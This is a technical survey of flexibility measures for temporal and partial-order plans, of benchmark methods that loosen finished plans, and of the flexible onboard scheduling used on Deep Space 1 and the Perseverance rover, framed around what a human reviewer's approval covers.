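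This assumes that the executor chooses the time of every event. In an STN with uncertainty, the environment sets some durations. *Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (Umbrico, 2019) gives the example of a satellite that can't control when its ground station is visible. The network then has to be dynamically controllable, meaning that the executor can succeed without knowing such times in advance.

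Suppose filling the tyres takes between 4 and 6 units, and a worker who needs 2 units' notice must arrive at the exact moment they are full. Each duration has a right time to call the worker, but the executor can't know it in advance, so the network isn't dynamically controllable. It becomes dynamically controllable if the worker may arrive up to 2 units early, because calling 2 units after filling starts always works.

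Common measures of flexibility in a simple temporal network (STN) treat the time of every event as the executor's choice. A network can therefore score well and still leave the executor without a reliable strategy.

### Why summed slack overcounts

The obvious way to measure freedom of timing is to add up the ranges of possible times for each event. Suppose the chassis must arrive and mounting must start between time 0 and time 10, with the chassis arriving no later than mounting starts. Either event can happen at any time in the window, so each range is 10 and the sum is 20.

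The executor can't use all 20 units independently. If the chassis arrives at time 7, for example, mounting has only 3 units left. If two people had to choose the times without consulting each other, someone would have to split the window between them. The chassis could then arrive at any time up to 5, say, and mounting could start at any time from 5 onward. Wherever the split falls, the two ranges add up to 10.

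Adding up each event's slack can overstate a plan's flexibility, and the error grows with the number of events. In *Flexibility and Decoupling in the Simple Temporal Problem*, Wilson, Klos and colleagues describe three events that must happen in order within five time units. The events' summed slack is 15, the same as for three unordered events, but only 5 units are independent. The paper instead assigns each event an interval so that any combination of times from the intervals is a valid schedule, and measures flexibility as the largest possible total length of these intervals.

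In *Temporal Flexibility Revisited*, Mountakis, Klos and Witteveen (2015) use a picture to explain how summed slack differs from Wilson and colleagues' measure. With the chassis's arrival time on one axis and the start of mounting on the other, the valid schedules fill a triangle, half of a 10-by-10 square. Summed slack is the sum of the side lengths of the smallest box that contains the triangle, while Wilson and colleagues' measure is the same sum for a box that fits inside it, such as a 5-by-5 box. They also showed that a program can compute either measure in cubic time.

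The intervals are more useful to a reviewer than their total. Every combination of times within them works, which is a demonic guarantee, so a reviewer could approve the intervals and leave the choice of times within them to the executor. A range of possible times gives only an angelic guarantee, meaning that each time works if the executor chooses the others to suit it.

The intervals exclude some good schedules, such as the one where the chassis arrives at time 7 and mounting starts at time 9. But several executors can share the intervals without coordinating, and Wilson and colleagues proved that an STN can be divided among executors without reducing its flexibility, by their measure.

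Wilson and colleagues' measure can also undercount flexibility. Witteveen, in *Optimising Flexibility for Simple Temporal Networks*, considers two events that must happen at the same moment, at any time between 0 and 100. Summed slack is 200, while Wilson and colleagues' measure is 0, because neither event can move if the other stays put. Witteveen suggests the answer should be 100, since the executor can choose one time freely and that choice fixes the other.

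Independent intervals also understate flexibility when two events must be close together. If the first can happen at any time from 0 to 100 and the second must follow within 2 units, the intervals from which their times can be chosen independently total only 2 units. Witteveen proposes measuring only some of the events, chosen so that the executor can always find times for the rest. Choosing the best events is NP-hard, but approximate methods raised the measured flexibility by 20 to 50% in some benchmark cases. This weakens the guarantee of independence, because the executor must fit the remaining events around the measured ones.

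### How much a delay would disturb

A reviewer may care more about what happens when something runs late than about how many schedules are available. *Generating Robust Schedules through Temporal Flexibility*, by Policella, Smith and colleagues, uses three measures. The first is the number of unordered pairs, which is 4 for the wheel-fitting plan. The second, fluidity, is the average slack between pairs of activities as a percentage of the schedule's length. The third, disruptibility, divides each activity's slack by the number of activities that would have to shift if it used all of that slack, and averages the results. Despite the name, a higher disruptibility score means a more stable schedule.

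Suppose the factory runs steps in parallel where it can, finishes in 13 time units, and has a deadline of 16. Pressurizing can slip by 3 units, but inflating and mounting then slip too, so it scores 3/3 = 1. The chassis can be 10 units late and delay only mounting, so it scores 10/2 = 5. The score assumes the largest possible delay, so it doesn't show that the chassis could be 7 units late without affecting any other step.

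Policella and colleagues point out that a schedule may involve many people, and that changing everyone's tasks can cause confusion. Unlike flex and summed slack, disruptibility partly accounts for this.

*New Perspectives on Flexibility in Simple Temporal Planning* (Huang, Lloyd and colleagues, 2018) extends the geometric picture to any number of events. Each event has its own axis, and the valid schedules fill a solid with flat sides. The solid's volume measures how many schedules there are, as *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) also notes.

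For a fixed set of instantaneous events that share a time window, volume is proportional to the number of linearizations. With two events, one ordering constraint removes one of the two sequences and half of the square of possible times. If the five wheel-fitting steps were instantaneous, their ordering constraints would leave 8/120 of the volume. Computing the volume exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting linearizations, and Huang and colleagues say it is infeasible for STNs with more than about ten dimensions.

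Volume also does not reflect the shape of the solid. Huang and colleagues compare a 10-by-10 rectangle with a 50-by-2 one. If a delay uses up one unit of one event's range, the area of the first rectangle falls from 100 to 90, whichever event is late. The area of the second falls to 98 or 50, depending on the event, for an average of 74.

Two proposed measures take shape into account. One divides the solid's volume by its surface area, and the other uses the size of the largest ball that fits inside. The centre of the ball is the schedule with the most room for error. For the chassis and mounting, the ball has a radius of about 2.9, and its centre puts the arrival at about time 2.9 and the start of mounting at about 7.1. Without the ordering constraint, the radius would be 5.

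Huang and colleagues compare these measures with summed slack, Wilson and colleagues' intervals and a 2002 measure by Hunsberger that adds the slack between each pair of events. They judge all five by four properties:

| Measure | Never rises when someone adds an event | Falls towards zero as more ordered events share a window | Rewards a larger ball when volumes are equal | Rises when the network permits more |
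|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed slack | No | No | No | Not always, but never falls |
| Hunsberger's measure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independent intervals | No | No | No | Not always, but never falls |
| Volume ÷ surface area | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Largest ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always, but never falls |

The ball does best overall, but the last column matters most to a reviewer who wants to know how much an approval covers. Dividing volume by surface area fails here because cutting off a corner of the solid can raise the score. Schedules in a corner have little room for error, so removing them improves the average. The score can help identify schedules to avoid, but it doesn't measure how much the plan permits.

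The two new measures also rest on different assumptions about the executor. Huang and colleagues explain that volume divided by surface area reflects how likely a randomly chosen schedule is to survive a disturbance, while the ball reflects the room around the best-placed schedule. Neither covers an executor that picks the riskiest permitted schedule, which may lie at a limit and fail after the slightest delay. *Measuring and Optimizing Durability against Scheduling Disturbances* (Lee, Ojha and Boerkoel, 2019) extends the idea to specific schedules with a measure called durability. Durability would probably be more informative to a reviewer who knows which schedule the executor intends to follow.

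Huang and colleagues assume that every event is equally likely to be late, and by the same amount, though they acknowledge that other assumptions would suit other applications. Brooks, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, had already objected that flexibility measures ignore what people know about the causes of delays, such as how long a robot takes to travel between two places. They use probability distributions for the durations and measure the chance that the plan succeeds. This seems closer to what an operator wants to know, provided that someone can supply realistic distributions.

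### Harmless and consequential choices

None of these measures reflects how much a choice matters. Islam and colleagues caution that the link between flex and practical adaptability depends on the domain, and the same is true of its link to risk. In the factory, flex gives equal weight to two pairs of events. It hardly matters whether the wheels arrive before or after the air container is full, but if the chassis arrives before the tyres are full, it blocks the fire door while they are flat.

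The following table shows what happens when a reviewer adds one constraint to the wheel-fitting plan:

| Added constraint | Flex | Permitted sequences | Sequences that block the door while the tyres are flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Wheels before pressurizing | 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Wheels before chassis | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| Chassis before inflating | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Inflating before chassis | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

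Of the four constraints, the one that keeps the most sequences makes every run block the fire door. Only one constraint keeps the door clear, and it looks the most restrictive because moving the chassis after inflating also means moving it after the wheels have been moved and after pressurizing. A program that maximized flex or the number of sequences would choose this constraint only if someone had made keeping the fire door clear a requirement.

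Flex also doesn't count choices of method. If the abstract task "have inflated wheels at station 2" replaces three of the plan's steps, the plan has only three items. Two of their three pairs are ordered, so flex falls from 0.4 to 0.33, even though the plan now permits ten sequences instead of eight.

Permissive controller synthesis, a technique from formal verification, lets people weight choices differently. It takes a model of a system and a requirement, and produces a controller that may allow several actions in each state. Every way of choosing among the allowed actions must meet the requirement. Each disallowed action carries a penalty set beforehand, and the program looks for the controller with the lowest total penalty.

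Suppose the chassis must not wait at station 2 while the tyres are flat. The factory sets a penalty of 1 for each state in which the controller disallows the chassis move. The penalty for disallowing pressurizing is 5, because pressurizing gives the workers something useful to do when the wheels are late. The controller with the lowest total penalty disallows only the chassis move, and only until the tyres are full. Its total penalty is 4, because the chassis could otherwise move too early in four states: before anything has happened, after the wheels arrive, after the container is full, and after both.

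Flex would rank the restrictions differently. Keeping the chassis back removes three of the plan's four unordered pairs, while making pressurizing wait for the wheels removes only one. Under the factory's penalties, making pressurizing wait would carry a penalty of at least 5.

These penalties measure the value of the choices the executor loses, but not the harm the remaining choices could do. The controller avoids harm only if the requirement rules it out. If the requirement doesn't mention the fire door, the controller with the lowest penalty, zero, allows all eight sequences.

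## Benchmark experiments on loosening finished plans

Most planners produce a fixed sequence, so researchers have written programs that turn a finished sequence into a looser plan. They test these programs on problems from the International Planning Competition, which are grouped into domains such as running lifts or collecting samples with rovers. Some programs only remove ordering constraints, while others also reverse the order of steps, give steps different objects or replace them. Someone who has approved the original sequence may care more about which of these changes a program makes than about how much it raises flex.

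### Keeping only the constraints that have a reason

Explanation-based order generalization, which Kambhampati and Kedar published in 1994, works through the sequence one precondition at a time. It finds the earliest step that supplies the condition and whose effect survives until the step that needs it runs, and it keeps those two steps in order. Any other step that destroys the condition must stay before or after the pair, as it was in the original sequence. The method drops all other ordering constraints.

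For the factory's original wheel-fitting sequence, this keeps the four constraints in the table of steps and gives the plan with eight linearizations.

The method takes polynomial time, but always choosing the earliest producer can leave an unnecessary constraint. Muise and colleagues give an abstract example that can be retold with kitchen tasks. One helper brings flour, a second brings flour and eggs, and then the cook starts. Both helpers also run errands that the goal requires, so the plan needs both trips. The method links the flour to the first helper and the eggs to the second, which makes the cook wait for both even though waiting for the second would be enough.

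### Searching for the fewest constraints

Muise and colleagues look for the loosest plan by translating the problem into partial weighted MaxSAT, which has hard rules that every solution must obey and soft rules that a solver satisfies as far as it can. In their encoding, the hard rules require the ordering constraints to form a strict partial order and the plan to pass the causal-link test.

Each possible ordering constraint has a soft rule against it, so the best solution has as few constraints as possible, which makes it a minimum reordering. To get a minimum deordering instead, the program adds hard rules against any constraint that the original plan didn't have.

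One of the hard rules makes the program include implied constraints. This rule applies to every group of three steps, so a plan with 200 steps needs about eight million copies of it. Muise and colleagues typically couldn't encode plans with more than 200 steps.

"Minimum" also means only the minimum among plans that pass the causal-link test, which rejects some valid plans. In the tool store, two constraints are enough, but the program would keep three.

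In their 2016 experiments, Muise and colleagues used the planner Mercury to generate 394 sequential plans in 15 domains, and they could encode 323 of them. For all 323, order generalization left exactly as many constraints as the minimum deordering. This result isn't guaranteed, because order generalization can in theory leave an unnecessary constraint, like the cook's wait.

The solver also found a provably minimum reordering for 275 of the plans. For 76 of these, reordering gave a higher flex than deordering. Average flex rose from 0.28 to 0.37 in the airport domain and from 0.31 to 0.36 in the depot domain, but by 0.02 or less in the other 13 domains.

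A small average can hide a large difference in the number of permitted sequences. Muise and colleagues could count these sequences, called linearizations, for both versions of 203 plans. Reordering increased the number in 48 and reduced it in 3. In one airport problem, it multiplied the number by more than 10¹³.

These figures come only from domains where order can vary. Muise and colleagues left out 18 of the 33 domains for which they had enough plans, because the average flex in each was below 0.1 and they considered the plans already as loose as possible. In many planning problems, then, removing or changing constraints adds little freedom, as measured by flex.

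### Giving steps different objects

A plan may be rigid because it uses the same object for everything. In *Optimising Partial-Order Plans Via Action Reinstantiation*, Waters, Padgham and Sardina describe two rovers that start at the same place. Their example plan sends rover 1 to collect soil at one site and then rock at another. Its four steps must stay in order because rover 1 must collect the soil before it leaves the first site.

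If rover 2 collects the rock instead, each rover only has to arrive before it collects its sample. Two of the six pairs of steps remain ordered, so flex rises from 0 to 0.67 and the steps can run in six different orders.

Waters and colleagues add rules about objects to the MaxSAT problem so that the program can change which objects a step uses. Each parameter of a step must have exactly one object, and a causal link must involve the same objects at both ends. A step that moves rover 2 then doesn't threaten a condition about rover 1. The program can swap one rover for another, but it can't replace driving with a different kind of action.

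The experiments used 2,429 plans from three planners. On average, changing objects as well as order raised flex by 20% over order generalization, while reordering alone raised it by 2 or 3%. The largest gains were in the freecell and pipesworld domains, where flex nearly doubled.

These averages cover only plans for which every method found a solution. The program that changed both objects and order found one for 52% of plans and ran for 22 minutes on average. The 20% gain therefore applies only when the method works, and a user shouldn't expect that gain when trying it on a new plan. Order generalization took less than three seconds on 88% of plans. It also found the best possible result in 45% of the cases where the slower program could prove what that was.

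Waters and colleagues suspect that interchangeable objects add to the difficulty. If two rovers are identical in the model, swapping them throughout a plan gives another plan with the same flex, and the solver may spend time on both.

### Grouping steps into blocks

With only one lift, a plan can't be made more flexible by using a different one. Noor and Siddiqui (2026) shorten their earlier lift example to nine steps in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*. The lift starts on floor 3, moves down to floor 2, takes one passenger up to floor 3, and returns to floor 2. It then collects another passenger from floor 1 and brings them to floor 2. Order generalization can't remove any constraints, because every step depends on where the lift is.

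Block deordering, which Siddiqui and Haslum introduced in 2012, groups the steps of each trip into a block so that either trip can go first. It starts with the result of order generalization and examines the reasons for each remaining ordering constraint. If putting some steps into a block removes every reason for a constraint, it drops the constraint and starts again from the beginning of the plan.

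In the lift plan, the first trip's last step brings the lift to floor 2, where the second trip starts. The trips don't have to run in that order, because the first trip also starts on floor 2 and, as a block, leaves the lift's position unchanged. The lift's initial move can therefore supply the starting position for both trips. Once each trip is a block, 16 of the 36 pairs of steps are unordered, and flex rises from 0 to 0.44.

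Blocks can also leave open whether to mount the wheels or the top first, which ordering constraints couldn't do for the whole toy car. One block would move the chassis to station 2 and mount the wheels, and the other would move it to station 1 and mount the top. Either block could go first, but the chassis couldn't leave a station until the block was finished.

Noor and Siddiqui found that using blocks greatly increased average flex. In the gripper domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, it rose from 0.02 to 0.71. It rose from 0.01 to 0.32 in genome-edit-distances and from 0 to 0.23 in peg solitaire. Muise and colleagues had set aside all three domains. Plans there were nearly as loose as ordinary ordering constraints allowed, but blocks are a different kind of constraint and could loosen them further.

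As in the earlier lift example, however, flex exaggerates the executor's new freedom, because the steps of different blocks can't mix. Suppose a plan has two blocks of two ordered steps each. Four of its six pairs are unordered, so its flex is 0.67, the same as for the two-rover plan. But the rovers' steps can mix in six ways, while the blocks allow only two sequences. The difference grows with the length of the blocks:

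| Steps in each of two blocks | Flex | Sequences if the blocks can't mix | Sequences if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 2 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 2 | 184,756 |

A plan with many blocks can still offer a lot of choice, since ten blocks that can run in any order allow more than 3.6 million arrangements. It may also be easier to review than an ordinary partial order with the same flex, because the reviewer can treat each block as a single step and ignore how the blocks' contents might mix.

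### Replacing steps

Block substitution goes further by changing what the executor does. Suppose block X must come before block Y. The program looks for a replacement for Y that doesn't depend on X, as follows:

1. It works out the state that would hold if everything required before Y had happened except X.
2. It lists what the replacement must achieve. This includes everything Y supplied to the rest of the plan, along with any conditions that must survive from earlier blocks to later ones.
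3. It gives this smaller problem to an ordinary planner, which looks for solutions that cost no more than Y.
4. It puts each solution into the plan, restores the causal links and removes any threats.
5. It accepts the change only if flex rises and the plan's total cost doesn't.

If no replacement for Y works, the program tries to replace X instead.

In the lift example, suppose a second lift is waiting on floor 1. The program can replace the second trip's four steps with three that use this lift, which raises flex to 0.54. The first lift then no longer needs to return to floor 2 at the end of its trip, and removing that step leaves a seven-step plan. Noor and Siddiqui give its flex as 0.75, but only 12 of its 21 pairs of steps are unordered, so the correct figure is 0.57.

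Noor and Siddiqui tested the full procedure on 3,826 plans from 32 domains. Average flex was 0.200 after order generalization and 0.213 after the program tried to replace single steps. Block deordering raised it to 0.323, and a second round of substitution, which could replace whole blocks, raised it to 0.325. Grouping steps into blocks therefore produced almost nine-tenths of the gain from 0.200 to 0.325. Noor and Siddiqui explain that substitution helps mainly when a problem has spare resources, such as another lift, and that their program only tries to replace blocks it has already formed.

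### Comparing the methods

In September 2026, Islam and colleagues compared these methods on 3,345 plans from 46 domains:

| Method | Plans solved | Mean flex | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order generalization | 100% | 0.247 | 1.1 |
| MaxSAT reordering | 81.4% | 0.247 | 29.3 |
| MaxSAT reordering with changes of object | 47.8% | 0.249 | 58.8 |
| Block deordering | 100% | 0.339 | 44.0 |
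| Block substitution | 100% | 0.341 | 47.4 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the block methods substantially outperform MaxSAT, and call this somewhat counterintuitive because MaxSAT guarantees the minimum number of ordering constraints. But that guarantee applies only to plans made of ordinary ordering constraints, which cannot express that two trips may happen in either order but must not be interleaved. Even a better search for the fewest constraints would therefore not find the plans that block deordering finds.

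The scoring also puts MaxSAT at a disadvantage. When a method failed to solve a plan, Islam and colleagues gave it the score from order generalization, the lowest of any method. This can't explain the gap between reordering and block deordering. Reordering failed on 18.6% of plans and would have needed to gain about 0.5 on each to match block deordering's average, but it gained almost nothing on the plans it did solve.

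The result for changing objects is less secure. The method failed on more than half of the plans, and its gain on the others was suspiciously small, at about 0.004 per plan. In Noor and Siddiqui's tests, which used the same rule for failures, the method solved 54% of plans and raised the overall average from 0.20 to 0.25, a gain of about 0.09 per solved plan. Waters and colleagues' 20% increase amounts to about 0.08.

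If every plan in the 2026 comparison had gained 0.09, changing objects would have scored about 0.34, the same as the block methods. This assumption is generous because the unsolved plans might have gained less. Still, the method ran for an average of under a minute in the 2026 comparison and 17 minutes in Noor and Siddiqui's, so a shorter time limit may have lowered its score. Noor and Siddiqui also found that changing objects beat block substitution in 11 of their 32 domains.

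The block methods' lead of 0.09 in flex doesn't show that they permit more sequences, which neither Islam and colleagues nor Noor and Siddiqui counted. Blocks can even remove sequences. If two jobs, each with two steps in a fixed order, could previously be interleaved, putting each job in a block cuts the number of sequences from six to two without changing flex.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because the choice of plans changed average flex by more than most of the methods did. After order generalization, average flex was 0.40 in Waters and colleagues' tests, 0.25 in Islam and colleagues' and 0.20 in Noor and Siddiqui's.

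### When a loosened plan is no longer the approved plan

For a reviewer, a more useful ranking goes by what each method may change:

| The program may | Method | Is the approved sequence still permitted? | Has the reviewer seen every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove constraints | Order generalization; minimum deordering | Yes | Yes |
| Remove constraints and form blocks | Block deordering | Not if it mixed steps from different blocks | Yes |
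| Reverse orders | Minimum reordering | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Change objects | Waters and colleagues' method | Not if any object changed | Not with the new objects |
| Change steps | Block substitution | Not if any step changed | Not necessarily |

A reviewer who approves a fixed sequence approves only one run, so removing even one constraint can permit runs the reviewer never considered. Deordering stays within the approval only if the reviewer has agreed that the executor may choose the order wherever the model doesn't require a particular one. Reordering needs broader agreement because it can forbid the approved sequence, as it did with the toy car.

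The program departs most clearly from the accepted plan when it changes objects. A step includes the objects it uses, so driving rover 1 and driving rover 2 are different steps, even if the rovers are identical in the model. The reviewer may have accepted the plan because rover 1 had just passed an inspection. A plan that sends rover 2 has the same goal, but it is a new plan and should go back to the reviewer, as should a plan in which the program has replaced steps.

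Deleting steps needs the same care. Muise and colleagues' encoding can be set to remove steps the goal doesn't need, and Noor and Siddiqui add a similar stage, which reduces plan cost by about 6% on average. If the factory's plan included reading the pressure gauge, and no later step required the reading, these programs could remove that step as redundant, even though a reviewer might consider it the most important one in the plan.

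The benchmark results suggest that a strict reviewer would usually give up little flexibility. In the 2026 comparison, block substitution scored only 0.002 higher than block deordering, which keeps the original steps and objects. Reordering had the same average as order generalization, although reordering occasionally matters a great deal, as in the airport problems. Changing objects is the main exception, at least in domains with spare rovers or vehicles.

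Loosening the plan before the review would be simpler still. The reviewer would then approve the constraints, objects and steps that the executor will receive, and nobody would have to decide how far the approval of a fixed sequence extends. However, the reviewer would have more possible runs to consider.

### Limits of a fully known world

All these benchmarks assume, as classical planning does, that the world is fully known, and the programs never carry out the plans. The studies measure how many pairs of steps a method leaves unordered, but not whether an executor following the looser plan finishes more often or recovers faster when a lift breaks down.

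The averages aren't estimates of results in practical work either. Competition organizers choose domains to challenge planners, and some domains contribute many more plans than others. Lifts account for 742 of Noor and Siddiqui's 3,826 plans. The 3,826 plans come from only 950 problems, because the researchers kept every plan their planner found for each problem. Many are therefore alternative solutions to the same problem, so significance tests that treat them as independent will overstate the certainty of the results.

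Most importantly for a reviewer, these benchmarks can't measure how often loosening removes a constraint that mattered. A correct program removes only constraints that are unnecessary in the model. In a benchmark, nothing exists outside the model, so those constraints never mattered. In a factory, the original order may have avoided a problem that nobody wrote down, such as the leaking air container.

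Researchers could measure this risk on the same benchmarks with a test that none of these studies ran. They would delete a precondition or an effect from the model, loosen the plans, and check the permitted sequences against the complete model. The share of sequences that fail would show how much each method depends on the model being right.

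## Flexible plans on spacecraft and rovers

Space missions have run partly open plans since 1999, whereas none of the benchmark studies carried out the plans they loosened. Perseverance, a NASA rover on Mars, has used such plans almost continuously since October 2023.

### The cost of rigid plans

Sojourner, the small rover that reached Mars with the Pathfinder mission in 1997, did nothing for 40% to 75% of the time because its plans had failed, according to an estimate cited in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2013). The paper doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so it is only a rough guide. But mission staff typically send a rover new commands once a day, so one failed step can waste the rest of the day.

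Making a new plan after every failure would waste less of a rover's time, but Bresina and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because rover computers are slow and some alternatives need preparation, such as warming up a backup system. Many actions are also risky enough that mission staff have to approve them in advance. A typical daily plan has about a hundred actions, and staff must be able to understand and simulate it in the time they have.

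Staff can instead allow extra time and energy for every step, but this causes a different kind of waste. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, report that activities on Curiosity, a rover that landed in 2012, took 28% less time than predicted on average. Under a fixed timetable, a rover that finishes early has to wait for the next scheduled start. In a small example from Bresina and colleagues, a plan that allows for the worst case always earns 10 points of scientific value, while a more ambitious plan earns 32 on average but nothing in the worst case.

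### Remote Agent

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Controllers sent it goals, and a planner on the spacecraft worked out a plan, so people had approved the goals and the software but not the particular plan. The plan fixed the activities and the constraints between them, but gave start and end times as ranges. A second program, the executive, chose the exact times and turned each activity into detailed commands.

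Remote Agent ran the spacecraft for most of a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. Then, according to the news site SpaceDaily, it failed to shut down the ion engine when expected. The component that issued commands had stopped, while other parts of the software kept running. Controllers halted the experiment that afternoon.

The cause was a deadlock, in which part of a program waits forever for something that can no longer happen. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. Three days after the failure, Remote Agent made a new plan and flew the spacecraft for six more hours, completing the experiment's objectives.

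*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes an earlier check of part of the executive with a model checker. The check found five errors in how simultaneous processes interacted, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The bug behind the deadlock was identical to one of the five, but was in a part of the system the check had not covered.

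The plan was not at fault. Someone who verified every execution it permitted would still have missed the deadlock, because they would have assumed that the executive worked.

The experiment was also short, and few later missions have used onboard planners. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists only four spacecraft that had them before Perseverance. Three were technology demonstrations. The fourth, the satellite Earth Observing One, used its planner for more than 12 years, but Reich and Chien consider Perseverance a much more complex mission in a less predictable environment.

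### Flexible on Earth, fixed on Mars

Staff used a program called MAPGEN to plan activities for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. MAPGEN stored the limits on when activities could happen as a simple temporal network. Agrawal and colleagues write that users could drag an activity along the timeline until it reached its earliest or latest permitted start.

Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust* that until Perseverance got its new planner, every Mars rover ran a master sequence, which fixed the order and timing of its activities, heating and naps. This format couldn't express time windows or dependencies between activities, so staff had to choose one timetable before sending the plan. A single timetable also suited staff because they had to check each day's plan in advance.

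In 2007, engineers proposed putting a scheduler on the 2004 rovers, along with software for choosing scientific targets, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The mission approved the targeting software but not the scheduler. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler and decided against it.

### What Perseverance's operators specify

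Perseverance landed in February 2021 and at first used master sequences too. On 5 October 2023, it switched to Simple Planner, which combines an onboard scheduler with planning tools on Earth. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, illustrate the change with three activities:

| Activity | Start in the master sequence | Constraints in the flexible plan |
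|---|---|---|
| Observe from a distance | 11:54:30 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; about 53 minutes; warm mast and camera |
| Drive | 13:12:34 | After the observations; warm motors; not during a radio pass |
| Take pictures after the drive | 15:19:50 | After the drive; not at the same time as the observations |

The dependencies put these activities in a fixed order, so the plan has a flex of 0, but its timing can still vary. Operators can loosen the order by leaving out a dependency, or set an exact start time for an activity.

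Each activity also has a priority, a predicted duration and energy use, and a list of resources it can't share, such as the robotic arm. Operators set a minimum battery charge for the whole plan. The rover adds the heating, wake-ups and naps itself.

A dependency can require an earlier activity to succeed or only to finish, and it can also let the later activity run if the earlier one was never scheduled. Parjan and Gaines describe a test with a chain of activities in which C needed A to succeed, while D needed C either to finish or to be left out of the schedule. When the engineers made A fail, the scheduler dropped C but still ran D. D's dependency keeps it from running before C without letting one failure cancel the rest of the day's activities.

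An approved plan can therefore permit executions that omit steps, whereas every linearization of an ordinary partial-order plan contains all its steps. Optional activities add to this freedom because the rover runs them only if it has enough time and energy. A plan with five optional activities may allow as many as 32 combinations of them, not counting the possible orders.

Operators leave much less freedom in how an activity is carried out. Each activity runs command sequences that staff have prepared. The scheduler can choose between alternative versions of an activity, but Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, lists this among the features the mission has decided not to use because the benefit didn't justify the work. Driving is an important exception, since separate navigation software can choose the route.

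The activities are also familiar. Before testing the scheduler, the mission had about 500 Martian days of data on activity durations, equipment temperatures and battery charge. Its experience is weak evidence about how to approve plans for an executor that can take a wide range of poorly understood actions.

### How the rover settles the rest

The onboard scheduler takes activities in order of priority and schedules each for a time that satisfies the constraints. It doesn't move an activity it has already placed to make room for a later one. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the rover needs such a simple method because its scheduler runs several thousand times more slowly than on a typical laptop.

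A separate controller checks the schedule about once a second. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay one that isn't ready. If the delay grows too long, the controller cancels the start and the scheduler tries to reschedule the activity. The scheduler also makes a new schedule after a failure or when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. Reich and Chien found that the scheduler ran about 16 times per sol on average in flight, and between 5 and 55 times on individual sols.

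Experienced operators sometimes expected the rover to choose a time that would reduce heating or let it sleep longer. Hazelrig and colleagues instead trained them to expect an activity to start as early as its window allowed, nine times out of ten, even if this wasted energy. An executor that follows this simple rule is easier to predict than one that searches for the best schedule. Operators who want a later start can change the window, and the planning tools can adjust windows to save energy.

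The scheduler also has limited authority. It can't change the times reserved for communication, and its requests to sleep go through the same checks as commands from Earth (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Other software monitors power, temperature and faults. These protections already existed to guard against human mistakes, so the rover's safety doesn't depend entirely on the plan or its reviewers.

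### Reviewing a plan in a few hours

Staff have about six and a half hours on average to prepare and approve each plan. A scheduler on Earth, which uses the same core method as the rover's, first predicts when each activity will run. If an activity doesn't fit, staff can use a tool called Crosscheck to find out why.

Agrawal and colleagues describe Crosscheck, which reruns the scheduler with only the higher-priority part of the list, halving the range of possible cut-offs each time, until it finds the point at which the activity first fails to fit. It then compares the times each constraint allows, first separately, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest set with no time in common. For example, an activity may have to follow a drive that ends after the activity's window closes. The user can then widen the window or move the drive. In realistic plans, the largest such set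 contained three constraints.

During weekly test sessions, science planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what they needed to change. Some found its terminology unfamiliar, and Agrawal and colleagues expected new users to need thorough training. This feedback was informal, and there was no comparison with planners who lacked the tool.

Crosscheck shows why one schedule left something out, but a reviewer also needs to know what other schedules are possible. Agrawal and colleagues mention a 2019 tool that displayed many simulated executions of a Perseverance plan and showed how often each activity failed to run and how often activities overlapped or changed order. This is much closer to reviewing a partly open plan, although a sample of executions can still miss a rare bad one.

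Mission engineers originally intended to "simulate the multiverse" of possible outcomes and prevent bad ones before approving a plan. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, engineers now simulate the most likely case, send the plan, and react to any problems that occur. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that time windows, dependencies and limits on overlap usually determine how the day will go, even if some activities happen in a different order. Engineers also avoid plans that could lead to very different days, such as one in which the rover might drill instead of driving.

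The staff rely on tight constraints and onboard protections to cover the possibilities they don't simulate. This seems reasonable when a bad schedule usually leads to a missed observation, but it would be a poor approach if the plan allowed executions that could cause serious harm the monitors wouldn't catch.

The simulation uses real flight software, but it has to predict temperatures and battery charge, and small differences in duration can trigger new schedules at different times. Connell and colleagues therefore built a tool that uses rover data to produce an "as-run" plan, a copy of the approved plan with the timing updated to match what happened. Staff use it to understand the day and to set up the next simulation. Under master sequences, staff had considered the original plan a good enough record.

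Much of the assurance came from testing the scheduler before the mission used it. Parjan and Gaines report that tests for the first version found 57 anomalies, including several critical heating problems. Reich and Chien count 182 completed test cases in the wider campaign. The team dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have tried many random variations, because real plans and flight data were available instead. Reich and Chien say Monte Carlo testing would have been critical if the rover had used the scheduler from landing.

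### Time and energy gained

By 25 September 2025, Perseverance had completed 384 flexible plans covering 656 sols, as Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars*. It had driven 17.4 kilometres under them and collected eight rock cores.

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the first year. By spending less time awake and heating its equipment less, the rover saved about 10% of the energy its generator produced. Drives could start earlier and sometimes end later, which added nearly 800 metres of driving in total and up to 75 metres to a single drive.

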